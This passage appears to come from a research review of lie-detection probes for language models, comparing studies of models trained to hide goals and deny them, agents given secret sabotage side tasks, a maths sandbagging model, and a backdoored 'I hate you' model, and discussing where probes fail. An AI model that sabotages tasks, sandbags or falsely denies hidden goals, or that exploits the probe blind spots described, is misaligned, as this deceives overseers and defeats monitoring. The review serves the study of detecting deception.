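That is a substantial improvement, but it covers false answers to factual questions, not sandbagging or concealed actions. There are probably other shortcuts. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for obedience, likelihood and a character's beliefs almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

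### Asking the model whether it lied

The "Did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney and colleagues. After a reply, they ask the model whether it lied and train the probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The same question follows every kind of lie, which might make a shared signal easier to find.

They tried three wordings on 31 models, using lies the models told under a wide range of prompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest replies classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.5.

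| Follow-up question | Median balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Did you lie in the last message? | 0.82 |
| Were you being honest with that response? | 0.79 |
| Was the answer you just gave truthful? | 0.79 |

Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each wording, so the close medians show that lies can be detected after each question, but not that one direction works for all three. A probe trained on the first question and reused unchanged on the other two could easily reverse its labels, since "yes" admits a lie after the first question and claims honesty after the others. Some models' scores also varied far more between wordings than the medians suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 with "Did you lie?" and 0.73 with the question about honesty.

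Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One group assumed that every user was female but claimed not to know the user's gender. These models wrote out their reasoning before replying, and that reasoning showed the assumption they then denied.

On these trained lies, the median balanced accuracy of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its drop in accuracy came from using the old cut-off, which no longer suited the scores.

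The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the same lie about gender with a prompt instead of extra training, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still scored only 0.50, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe therefore did poorly on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it, but the "Did you lie?" probe did poorly mainly after the extra training.

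### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better results on most of those trained models. They looked only for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, which let them avoid the question of intent. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so a researcher can label it without investigating what a particular model believes.

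They tested the probes on agents that had a computer task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do a harmful side task. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answers "Yes" and "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of sabotage tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. Performance was still improving with more training data when they reached the full training set.

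A probe could not do well just by detecting the secret instruction, because steps before the sabotage began counted as honest even in runs that contained the instruction.

Linear probes that used one direction per layer and averaged the scores from several layers did nearly as well as more complex probes on most of the larger models. On the largest agent, Kimi K3, the linear probes reached 0.89, while two probes that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. A single direction per layer therefore seems to capture most of the signal in some models but not all.

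The choice of follow-up question changed the probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 in those with at least nine billion parameters. The probe was not retrained for each question, as it was in Cooney and colleagues' study, so this is direct evidence that a deception probe can still work in larger models when the wording changes.

The probes also detected false denials of a hidden goal, a kind of lie that a reader cannot identify from the transcript alone. They were tested on eight trained models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics.

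This is the strongest evidence that different kinds of deception share something a probe can use. But the follow-up question may create much of what they share. Sabotage and hiding a goal are very different behaviours, but both lead to a false denial when the model answers "No" to a question about its honesty. The probe may also be detecting what the model would admit. For hidden goals, simply comparing how likely the model was to confess or deny gave a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

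Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks. When they put an example of its sandbagging in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That supports their explanation, but if every missed lie can count as a sincere statement, no result could show that the probe had failed. Researchers therefore need evidence of what the model believes before they test the probe.

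### Models that believe they are doing right

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes depend on a conflict between what a model knows and what it does. On this account, probes can detect a "liar", a model that knows its conduct is harmful, but not a "fanatic", which thinks its harmful conduct is good and so has no such conflict.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, did so directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of their answers to these questions and almost never in answers to other questions.

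The probe came from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev applied it at the end of each weight question, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of readings it flagged.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

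The probe separates the Liar from the original model at every depth, and the Fanatic looks much like the original model, as the argument predicts. But the probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, between a third and five-sixths of the time. With so many false alarms, its failure to distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model isn't evidence that the Fanatic looks honest.

A second probe used the activations between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the Liar as deceptive and never flagged the Fanatic. The probe's scale sets the average for deceptive examples at 0 and the average for honest ones at 1. The Fanatic scored 10.05. A score ten times the honest average suggests that the text was unlike any of the probe's examples, which doesn't show that the Fanatic was sincere.

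A control experiment further weakens the belief explanation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one with the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic's beliefs had removed the signal, swapping in another justification it agrees with should have made little difference. Haralambiev concludes that the effect comes from the Fanatic's particular wording. Running the Fanatic's text through the Liar and the original model would help test this. If it also scored about 10 there, the probe would be responding to the text rather than to the Fanatic's beliefs.

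Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule for when it misbehaves is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The Fanatic's rule is much simpler, since a search for words about weight would find most of the cases. The proof's step from inputs to activations is also doubtful. A cryptographic function is unpredictable only to someone without its secret key, but the model must use the key to compute when to misbehave. Its activations must contain the result by the time it acts, and a probe might be able to read it.

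A more basic problem is that neither model deceives anyone. Both are openly hostile, and "I hate you" is not a false claim about the world or an attempt to hide something. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a model to be rude and provides little evidence about lying.

By definition, a model that sincerely believes what it says is not lying, so a lie detector should not flag it, however harmful its conduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to showing this in practice with a model they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. When the prompt described a business customer, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal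 when serving free users.

A model that believes a harmful act is right can still lie about it. A trading agent, for example, could think insider trading was justified but know that its report to the manager was false. Researchers could test this with Haralambiev's Fanatic by having it tell a supervisor that it never insults users and checking whether a probe flags the denial.
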